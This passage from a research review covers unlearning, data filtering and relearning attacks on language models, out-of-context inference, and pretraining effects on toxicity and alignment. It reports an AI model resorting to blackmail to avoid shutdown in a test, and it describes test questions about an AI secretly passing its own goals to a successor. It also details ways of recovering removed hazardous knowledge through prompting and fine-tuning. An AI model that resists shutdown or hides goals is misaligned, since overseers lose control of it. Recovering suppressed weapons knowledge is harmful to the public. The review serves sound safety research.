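Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so researchers look for indirect evidence. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on their unlearned models' activations, using half of the WMDP questions, and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU had not merely hidden the knowledge. Deeb and Roger disagree, because probes read activations, which RMU is designed to disturb, and information can remain in the weights even if probes can't find it in the activations. They point out that probes also fail on RMU models from which people have extracted the answers with adversarial prompts.

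In another test, Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi give the answers to one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They interpreted this as a sign of robustness, but a model that lacks knowledge of a subject usually still writes readable text about it. The models that had never learned medicine, for example, gave wrong but readable answers about botulism. A model that writes gibberish on only one subject must still recognise that subject in some way.

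Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rephrasing the questions, or adding five worked examples to the prompt, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. A rise that large is possible only from a score below 10%, and guessing on WMDP would give 25%. The models with the lowest scores had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the knowledge.

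### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Further training is a stronger test, but it can also mislead. If researchers train an unlearned model on the missing facts and it then answers correctly, they may have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model can recall the remaining fifth, those facts must have been in the weights all along.

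Deeb and Roger applied this test to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They allowed each method to lower accuracy on the retain data by at most 5%. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

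Most of the knowledge learned in pretraining survived every unlearning method. Unlearned models regained at least 88% of the original model's score, including on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. If guessing scored 25%, the original model 60% and the unlearned model 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained 80% of the score above chance.

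Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the missing knowledge about dates. So the effort to protect other abilities does not fully explain why the methods failed.

The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. Testing on invented facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

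They also checked whether retraining could detect facts that were certainly still in the model. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Even if retraining failed to recover facts, that wouldn't prove they were gone, because an unlearning method might hide each one differently. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which researchers can't easily divide into unrelated facts.

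### Relearning after unlearning, filtering and routing

Many studies test unlearning by measuring how many training steps a model needs to relearn the forbidden subject. Deeb and Roger object that this number means little without a baseline. A model trained on filtered data provides that baseline, because it never learned most of the subject.

Shilov and colleagues made this comparison in their Wikipedia experiment, where they tried to remove biology knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

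| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

After RMU, the attacker thus had to do only about one-seventh of the work, presumably because most of the biology was still in the weights. The model trained with SGTM, Shilov and colleagues' form of gradient routing, took as long to relearn biology as the strictly filtered model. But it was slightly worse at general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, they repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its general knowledge. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

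Roland and colleagues compared GRAM, which confines restricted subjects to removable modules, with an unlearning method called MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the data it is meant to forget. On children's stories, the unlearned model predicted the removed topics about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 84% of its training. Fine-tuning on a small sample of those stories raised that figure to 98%, compared with a rise from 77% to 86% for GRAM and from 78% to 87% for filtering. MaxEnt's final figure was higher partly because it had removed less before fine-tuning.

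The larger test on real data gave a similar result, and fine-tuning reversed most of what MaxEnt had done. Roland and colleagues deliberately tested a limited attacker, who had about half a million tokens per subject. They expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model, as happened in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues.

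### Training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs

Lee and colleagues asked whether a model would resist relearning if its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned the material. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the oracle on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When the researchers trained both on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the oracle.

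The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the oracle. It behaved the same way as the other two, but learned Korean only about as fast as the oracle, so the ability to relearn quickly came from what the old weights still contained. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model and keep addition and subtraction.

This suggests making unlearning more robust by training a fresh student model on the unlearned model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. The student starts with no knowledge, so it can learn the forbidden subject only from the teacher's outputs, which reveal little about it if the unlearning succeeded. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. With all three, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained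 on filtered data.

A student also inherits its teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, RMU had lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 62%, while MaxEnt had lowered it only to 80%, and distillation gave weaker results after RMU than after MaxEnt. Distillation can also pass on traits that are not visible in the teacher's outputs, so a student may have unwanted traits even if its teacher appears clean.

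The main cost is computation, because the student has to learn everything else from scratch. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model and repaired it by distillation instead of starting with a new one. They call this method UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise N:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβN

If α is 0, the weights stay as they are. As α approaches 1, less of the old model remains, while β sets the strength of the noise. More damage slowed relearning but also increased the computation needed for repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It reduced labeling by much more, since filtering requires labeling the whole dataset.

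The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues reduced all the weights of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, by a quarter and then repaired the model. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are less expensive to run, and unlearning the teacher first would add little to the cost.

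### Stronger methods from 2026

More recent work tries to make unlearning last without rebuilding the model. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods are weak because they separate hazardous text from harmless text mainly along the few directions in which activations vary most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper's method also separates the two along minor directions, where changes mostly survive. After relearning, it produced markedly lower scores on the cybersecurity part of WMDP than existing methods did.

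Chen and colleagues' method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets to zero the large weights whose inputs are much more active on forget data than on retain data. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If harmless text barely activates that input, training on it can barely change the weight, so a pruned weight should stay close to zero. They tested this by retraining a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless data after unlearning.

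| Method | WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective Pruning (older method) | 51.5% | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while both forms of pruning kept theirs. Forget-Retain Pruning removed nearly half of the cybersecurity score above chance, but also more than a fifth of the MMLU score above chance. The deletion was therefore selective, but it considerably reduced the model's general knowledge and left much of its hacking knowledge in place. The test did not include retraining on cybersecurity material, which would reactivate the inputs to the deleted weights.

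Chen and colleagues did include that harder case on TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. In a model with 1 billion parameters, they measured how much of the forgotten answers the model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. After retraining on both forgotten and retained answers, this score rose from 0.11 to 0.74 with RMU but only from 0.06 to 0.10 with the new method. However, the pruned model scored 0.38 for general usefulness, compared with 0.60 for a model that was never trained on the forgotten answers. The model also learned the TOFU facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove.

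### Damage to related knowledge and false assurance

Unlearning often harms a model's knowledge of subjects close to the one it targets. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. The researchers used Wikipedia as retain data, rather than ordinary biology papers, the obvious choice for preventing this loss, because the method worked better when the retain data differed clearly from the forget data. Training on similar text could restore the removed knowledge.

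*RA²* (2026) attributes such damage to a lack of control over where the activations end up. Gradient ascent and RMU move them away from their original position, but not necessarily to a place that the rest of the network can use. *RA²* proposes moving the activations on hazardous text into the region where the original model represents similar harmless text. The model might then process a question about a dangerous virus in the way it processes ordinary virology, instead of producing gibberish.

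Some losses are hard to avoid because the knowledge has legitimate uses. Li and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of hacking may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, access to the original model. They also left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage.

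The value of suppression depends on who controls the weights. Li and colleagues had in mind a company that runs a model on its own servers and can apply unlearning again after a customer fine-tunes it, before putting it into service. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. They prefer removal because developers can't try every adversarial prompt and so tend to overestimate how well a model resists them.

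Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot repeat the unlearning, and the knowledge may return even if nobody tries to recover it. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance. Someone who adapted an unlearned model to an ordinary task could therefore restore hazardous knowledge by accident, and people relying on the published WMDP score might still think it was gone.

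## Inferring facts that were left out

Filtering avoids the traces that unlearning leaves in the weights, but a model may still infer the removed information from the documents that remain. Even if a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact, descriptions of standard laboratory methods may still imply it.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can combine such clues. They call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. It is inductive because the model draws one conclusion from many separate examples, and out-of-context because those examples appeared only in the training data, not in the prompt.

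### Locating a hidden city

The researchers replaced the names of five large cities with code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short exchanges, each giving the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place. One gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as about 11,800 kilometres. No exchange included the coded city's real name, and none was enough on its own to identify it.

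Several distances together do identify a place, as a small example on a flat map shows. Let the hidden city lie at (x, y), in units of 100 kilometres. It is 5 units from a town at (0, 0) and 5 units from another at (6, 0):

x² + y² = 25 and (x − 6)² + y² = 25

Each equation describes a circle. Subtracting one from the other gives x = 3, so y is either 4 or −4. A third town at (3, 10) is 6 units from (3, 4) and 14 from (3, −4), so the distance to that town determines which value of y is correct.

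Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't infer the location from a nearby city. With 500 known cities for each hidden one, the errors largely cancel, and an exact calculation could place the city to within roughly ten kilometres. The model was much less precise, with predicted distances to new faraway cities typically off by 283 kilometres.

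Even so, when asked which city the code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. Given a choice between the right local dish and four dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city because Paris is famous. For open questions, the researchers therefore used a baseline of how often the model gave the same answer when asked about the other code names. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

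The model's ability to identify a hidden city still depended on how famous the city was. It mistook Ankara for Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, but it could tell London from Paris, which are a similar distance apart. The researchers chose large, well-known cities for this reason, so the 56% figure applies to cities that are easy to identify.

### Coins, functions and hidden variables

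Four other tasks tested different kinds of inference.

| Task | Training data | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but above the baseline |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | Each function's formula | Right for most simple formulas, such as x + 14, but weak on more complex ones |
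| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions they were | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of named variables, each 0 or 1, were odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% average probability on the right value |

The coin task shows that a model can learn more than its answers show. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models often gave the wrong bias when asked, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned a higher probability to 80% than those trained on the 70% coin did. Using this difference, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 models by the coin they were trained on.

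GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. On three of these, it was no better at predicting the training data, so the improvement probably came from better inference. Both models are now old, and their failures are weak evidence of what current models can infer. Chance may also affect what a model infers. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 inferred missing members of a sequence in some training runs but not in others.

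### Where the reasoning happens

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer and reading list, uses the term for any conclusion that requires real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the model's context. One example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" presumably combines two facts within a single forward pass. If it instead wrote down the year, 1989, and then recalled the winner, that would be ordinary in-context reasoning.

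In the city task, the model seems to do much of the inference during training, as its weights change. To check this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning and had it answer without writing out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on cities, coins or parity, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have recalled the documents and worked out the answer when asked. The researchers did not test models that could write out their reasoning, which might well have solved the geometry.

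Conclusions a model draws during training are harder to oversee than those it draws in written reasoning. A company that runs a model can read its written reasoning and block a dangerous answer, but a conclusion drawn during training appears in no document or written step. A related effect is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

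*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests that these inferences may be simpler than they look. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated some of the tasks on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and found that fine-tuning often did little more than add the same vector to the model's activations, whatever the text. Training such a vector directly usually worked as well or better. They suggest that the model already represents the concept, such as Tokyo or a taste for risk, and that training steers the model toward it.

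The evidence for this explanation is weaker for cities. Fine-tuning all the layers barely produced the inference, fine-tuning a single layer had limited success, and the learned vectors did not resemble the difference between the activations for a code name and those for the real city. If the explanation is right, though, GPT-3.5 only had to attach a new label to a city that its training data covered at length. A model trained on filtered data may have no existing concept of the missing subject to which it could attach a label.

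### True and false inferences

Models can also fill a gap by inferring something false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements about invented people. The training data gave everyone's city but gave the language of only a fifth of the people. After learning that some residents of Paris spoke French, the models inferred that the others did too. They also tended to generalize links that the researchers had made up, such as one between a person's country and the programming language they used. A handful of examples could be enough for the models to make these inferences.

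Huang and colleagues ranked ten possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. When they paired cities with the correct languages, the expected answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. When they paired cities with the wrong languages, the average ranged from 0.19 in Gemma to 4.55 in Qwen, close to the 4.5 that a random order would give. Prior knowledge of cities such as Paris may have kept some models from learning the false links.

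The paper's mathematical analysis, which covers a one-layer model, traces the habit to gradient descent. Training favours weight matrices with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is low when a few shared patterns account for all the entries. A simplified table shows the effect:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | z |

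Training fixes every entry except z. The nuclear norm is √((z − 1)² + 4) when z is at most 1, and 1 + z when it is larger, so it is smallest at z = 1. In the preferred solution, therefore, Raul speaks French. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "codes in Java". The preference depends on the model multiplying two separate matrices. When Huang and colleagues merged them into one, the model could no longer make the inference.

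A model trained on filtered data might similarly form a confident false belief about the missing subject from a coincidence in the remaining documents.

### From distances to a real filter

The city task provided many clues. Each hidden city had about 5,000 documents, all relevant and consistent apart from the added errors. The instructions also described the model as working for a navigation company that gave real cities ID numbers. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training data contain many irrelevant documents, which could make inference harder, but that greater variety might help. In 2024 they thought models were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects.

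Filters used in practice also remove many of the clues a model could use to infer the missing facts, because they tend to discard harmless documents on related subjects. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on all the biology that remained and still scored near chance when they had to complete the answers.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on what a model can infer about something truly absent from its training. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which nobody was ever in check. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and they must respond at once. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move the player made above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

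The models had also partly inferred which replies are legal. Marosi and Antal used pairs of positions with the same two moves, where one move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that ignored the board would never prefer the legal move in both positions. The smallest model did so in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for normally trained models.

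Games without checks contain clues to this rule because players may never expose their own king, even when it is not under attack. In a version of the experiment that used loss masking, Marosi and Antal also masked the moves in positions where this restriction applied. Their estimate of how much the rest of the data taught the model about check fell by 63%, while masking random groups of moves lowered it by 19% or 33%.

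The inference was far from complete. A model that read replies to check but was never trained to predict them gave 48% of its probability to moves that left the king in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. The gap also widened as the models improved on the rest of the data. The masked model's odds of choosing a legal escape over a move that left the king in check were about 13% of a normal model's at first and about 1.4% later.

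Other skills were harder to infer. One notation for molecules uses a digit to mark where a ring closes. A model never trained to predict those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. This may be because the digit matters only where a ring ends, while the chess rule about exposing the king affects moves throughout a game.

Marosi and Antal also filtered out 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust when training a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model wrote Rust functions that compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. The filtered model's remaining ability may have come from other programming languages as well as from the Rust documents that were left.

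However, the models learned quickly once they were trained on the missing data. The Rust model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. In chess, learning an invented rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as learning the real one, so the other data had prepared the models for the real rule in particular. The models' scores before this training poorly predicted how fast they would learn, so a low score on a missing subject doesn't show how close a model is to learning it. Marosi and Antal point out that the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, while their Rust model received up to 13%.

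*Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained with and without the sentences that illustrate particular points of grammar. With the largest training sets, removing those sentences lowered accuracy to chance or below on every point except wording such as "there are many books", where the filter may have missed some examples. Removing the documents that supported particular facts had much less effect, but these models knew few facts in the first place. One answered 3.6% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge and another 13.4%.

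Maiwald and colleagues compared the predictions of a filtered and an unfiltered model with laboratory measurements on viral proteins. The filtered model's rank correlation was 0.116 lower, even though a model might be expected to infer a good deal about viral proteins because they obey the same chemistry as other proteins. After they fine-tuned both models on a mixture of viral and other measurements, the gap was still 0.063.

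### Whether a capable model could rederive the rest

These models were small or could not reason at length. A model capable of original research might work out missing knowledge after training by reasoning in writing over many steps. A reader asked Roland and colleagues whether GRAM, their method for confining knowledge to removable modules, would still be useful once models could do this. They replied that the question applies equally to filtering, and that both methods would still help. If a user fills the prompt with virology papers so that the model can derive instructions for a weapon, the company running the model can notice and intervene. The model would also need to process perhaps millions of tokens that an unfiltered model would not need.

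The argument about monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, and the reply applies only to a model given the virology in its prompt. Without that material, what a model can recover depends on the kind of knowledge. A theorem follows from axioms, but somebody usually has to measure how a particular protein behaves. Reasoning alone can't replace the measurement, though a model with access to a laboratory or raw data might repeat it.

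Researchers have begun to test whether models trained only on old texts can rediscover later findings. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the journal Nature, describes several such attempts. A model trained only on texts from before 1900 once produced the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of its sources.

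If later knowledge had leaked into the training data, it would be hard to tell whether a model had inferred a missing fact or learned it from the leak. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on texts from before 1931. According to 张, it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, and old sources often have wrong dates or digitisation errors. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes testing for such leaks by asking a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak, but wrong answers are evidence against one only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff.

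In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't make this kind of rediscovery. Zahavy writes that they might derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but have no mechanism for forming those assumptions. 张 describes an experiment consistent with this, in which a model trained on simulated planetary systems came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. But in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary experiment, considers that real conceptual progress. The proof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

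Rederiving filtered knowledge may be much easier than inventing general relativity, because much of what a filter removes is ordinary technical detail, and a model might recover some of it by combining known methods. To test this directly, researchers could train two versions of a research-capable model, one with data on a subject and one without, check the filtered version for leaks, and let both reason at length without a search tool. The questions should cover some facts that follow from the remaining science and others that only an experiment could establish. If the filtered model recovered only the derivable facts, it probably worked them out, but if it recovered both kinds, it had probably seen them in its training data.

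Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed cybersecurity data, but this doesn't settle whether models can infer facts that were left out. The model may have rederived some techniques, but it may also have learned them from general programming data or from documents that the filter missed.

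## Removing toxic text and stories of misaligned AI

Developers also filter out text because of the values it might teach. A model trained on a lot of abuse may write abuse, and one trained on many stories about treacherous machines may behave like those machines. A biology filter is meant to keep knowledge out of the model, but a model trained without toxic text should still be able to recognise an insult. Recognising harmful text is separate from being disposed to produce it, but a filter can reduce both.

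### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested what happens when developers leave toxic text in. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and added posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

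The models got better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan data rose. The researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none. But more heads in the 25% model reached high accuracy, and a developer would use these heads to control the model's behaviour.

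Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define the *entanglement* of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Subtracting one unit of toxicity from the activations then also removes 0.8 units of informality, whereas an overlap of 0.2 would remove only 0.2 units. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to store, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and the difference shrank as those patterns became more common. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little abusive text can't suppress toxicity without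 damaging something else.

To test this, Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as they generated text. They also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the output on two sets of prompts, from 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is for the model trained on clean data and the second is for the model trained with 10% 4chan data.

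| Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan produced more toxic text than the clean model. With any of these treatments, it produced less. However, medium and strong steering damaged its general ability more than the clean model's, as the last column shows. It is fairer to compare the clean model under strong steering with the 4chan model under medium steering, since both had a loss of nearly 2.9. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic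 on the other set (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is stronger evidence because the losses were almost equal. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed the same pattern, but the difference was only about two points.

When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The best share could be quite different for a larger model. The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic text. With 200 prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

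SLUNG, the loss-masking method of Wang and colleagues, also improved the model's recognition of toxic text without training it to write the toxic sentences. Li and colleagues instead accepted a more toxic base model and relied on later treatment to make it less toxic.

### Filtering, rewriting and refusing

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering alone with several ways of putting harmful material in context. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores, and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters. One model read only text with a score of 0. For others, a Llama model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the risks or the history. In one example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text with scores of 4 and 5 was turned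 into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why, and then into short pieces of moral education.

The final version also marked unsafe text with a special warning token. As the model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to be followed by the warning token.

The researchers then instruction-tuned all the models on data that included refusals. Finally, they fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with after this fine-tuning.

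| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 23.0% |
| With warning tokens and SafeBeam as well | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model comply more often than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The later rows don't isolate this effect, though, because refusal examples demonstrate the behaviour the test measures and would probably have helped a model trained on raw text too. The rewritten text is a better test of whether exposure in context helps, and it accounts for about ten points of the improvement.

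The results also depend on when the models are tested. Right after instruction tuning, hardly any model complied with harmful requests, and the models differed only when tested earlier or later.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

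A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned models would have seen almost no reason to change the pretraining data.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten text, refusals and other additions entered the training data. They were introduced at the beginning, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe after pretraining when it generated text in the ordinary way. The comparison included no model trained on raw text, so the result supports adding context to a filtered dataset but doesn't confirm that filtering is worse than leaving the data unfiltered.

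Their results also show that a model can represent harm clearly without that knowledge affecting its output. Probes separated safe from harmful text best when the additions started at the beginning of training, especially with the warning tokens. Yet in ordinary generation, the safest base models were those where the additions started after 20% or 60% of training. Starting at the beginning was best only with SafeBeam, which uses the model's prediction of the warning token to choose what to write.

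Rathi and Radford found that a model without medical knowledge was easier to train to refuse, which seems to contradict the result for training on safe text alone. But their model may have used unfamiliar medical words as a cue to refuse, and abusive or criminal requests rarely contain unfamiliar words.

### Learning how an AI behaves

Developers usually tell a chat model that it is an AI assistant, and the model then predicts what an AI assistant would write. Its training data contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off, so the model may learn to behave as these systems do. This effect is known as *self-fulfilling misalignment* and is a form of out-of-context reasoning.

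Anthropic has blamed this effect for its model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down in a 2025 test scenario. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now thinks the main cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They built a keyword filter that removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough to remove a document on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The researchers accepted many false positives, such as texts about electrical transformers, so that the filter would miss almost nothing.

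They also had language models write about 15 million documents, including news articles, lectures and science fiction. In half of them, an AI in a high-stakes situation chose a harmful action, and in the other half it considered a harmful action but chose a safe one. These documents made up about 1% of the training data of the models that received them.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

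| Training data | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | After later training, articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Filtered, with well-behaved AIs added | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices, but adding good examples lowered it much more. With those examples added, filtering made little further difference.

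The unfiltered model's 45% in the first row may partly reflect a poor grasp of the questions. With two options, random guessing gives 50%, and so does always choosing the first option, because the researchers presented each question with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, so the gap between it and the filtered model may exaggerate the influence of ordinary writing about AI.

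Other results are clearer evidence of that influence. When Tice and colleagues added the stories of misaligned AIs only at the very end of pretraining, the base model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time, far above chance. They also tested the models after later training, with and without a line telling them that they were AI assistants. On the textbook questions, this line raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 29% to 39%, but the filtered model's only from 25% to 26%. This would be expected if the unfiltered model had learned to associate AI assistants in particular with bad behavior.

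### What lasted and what went missing

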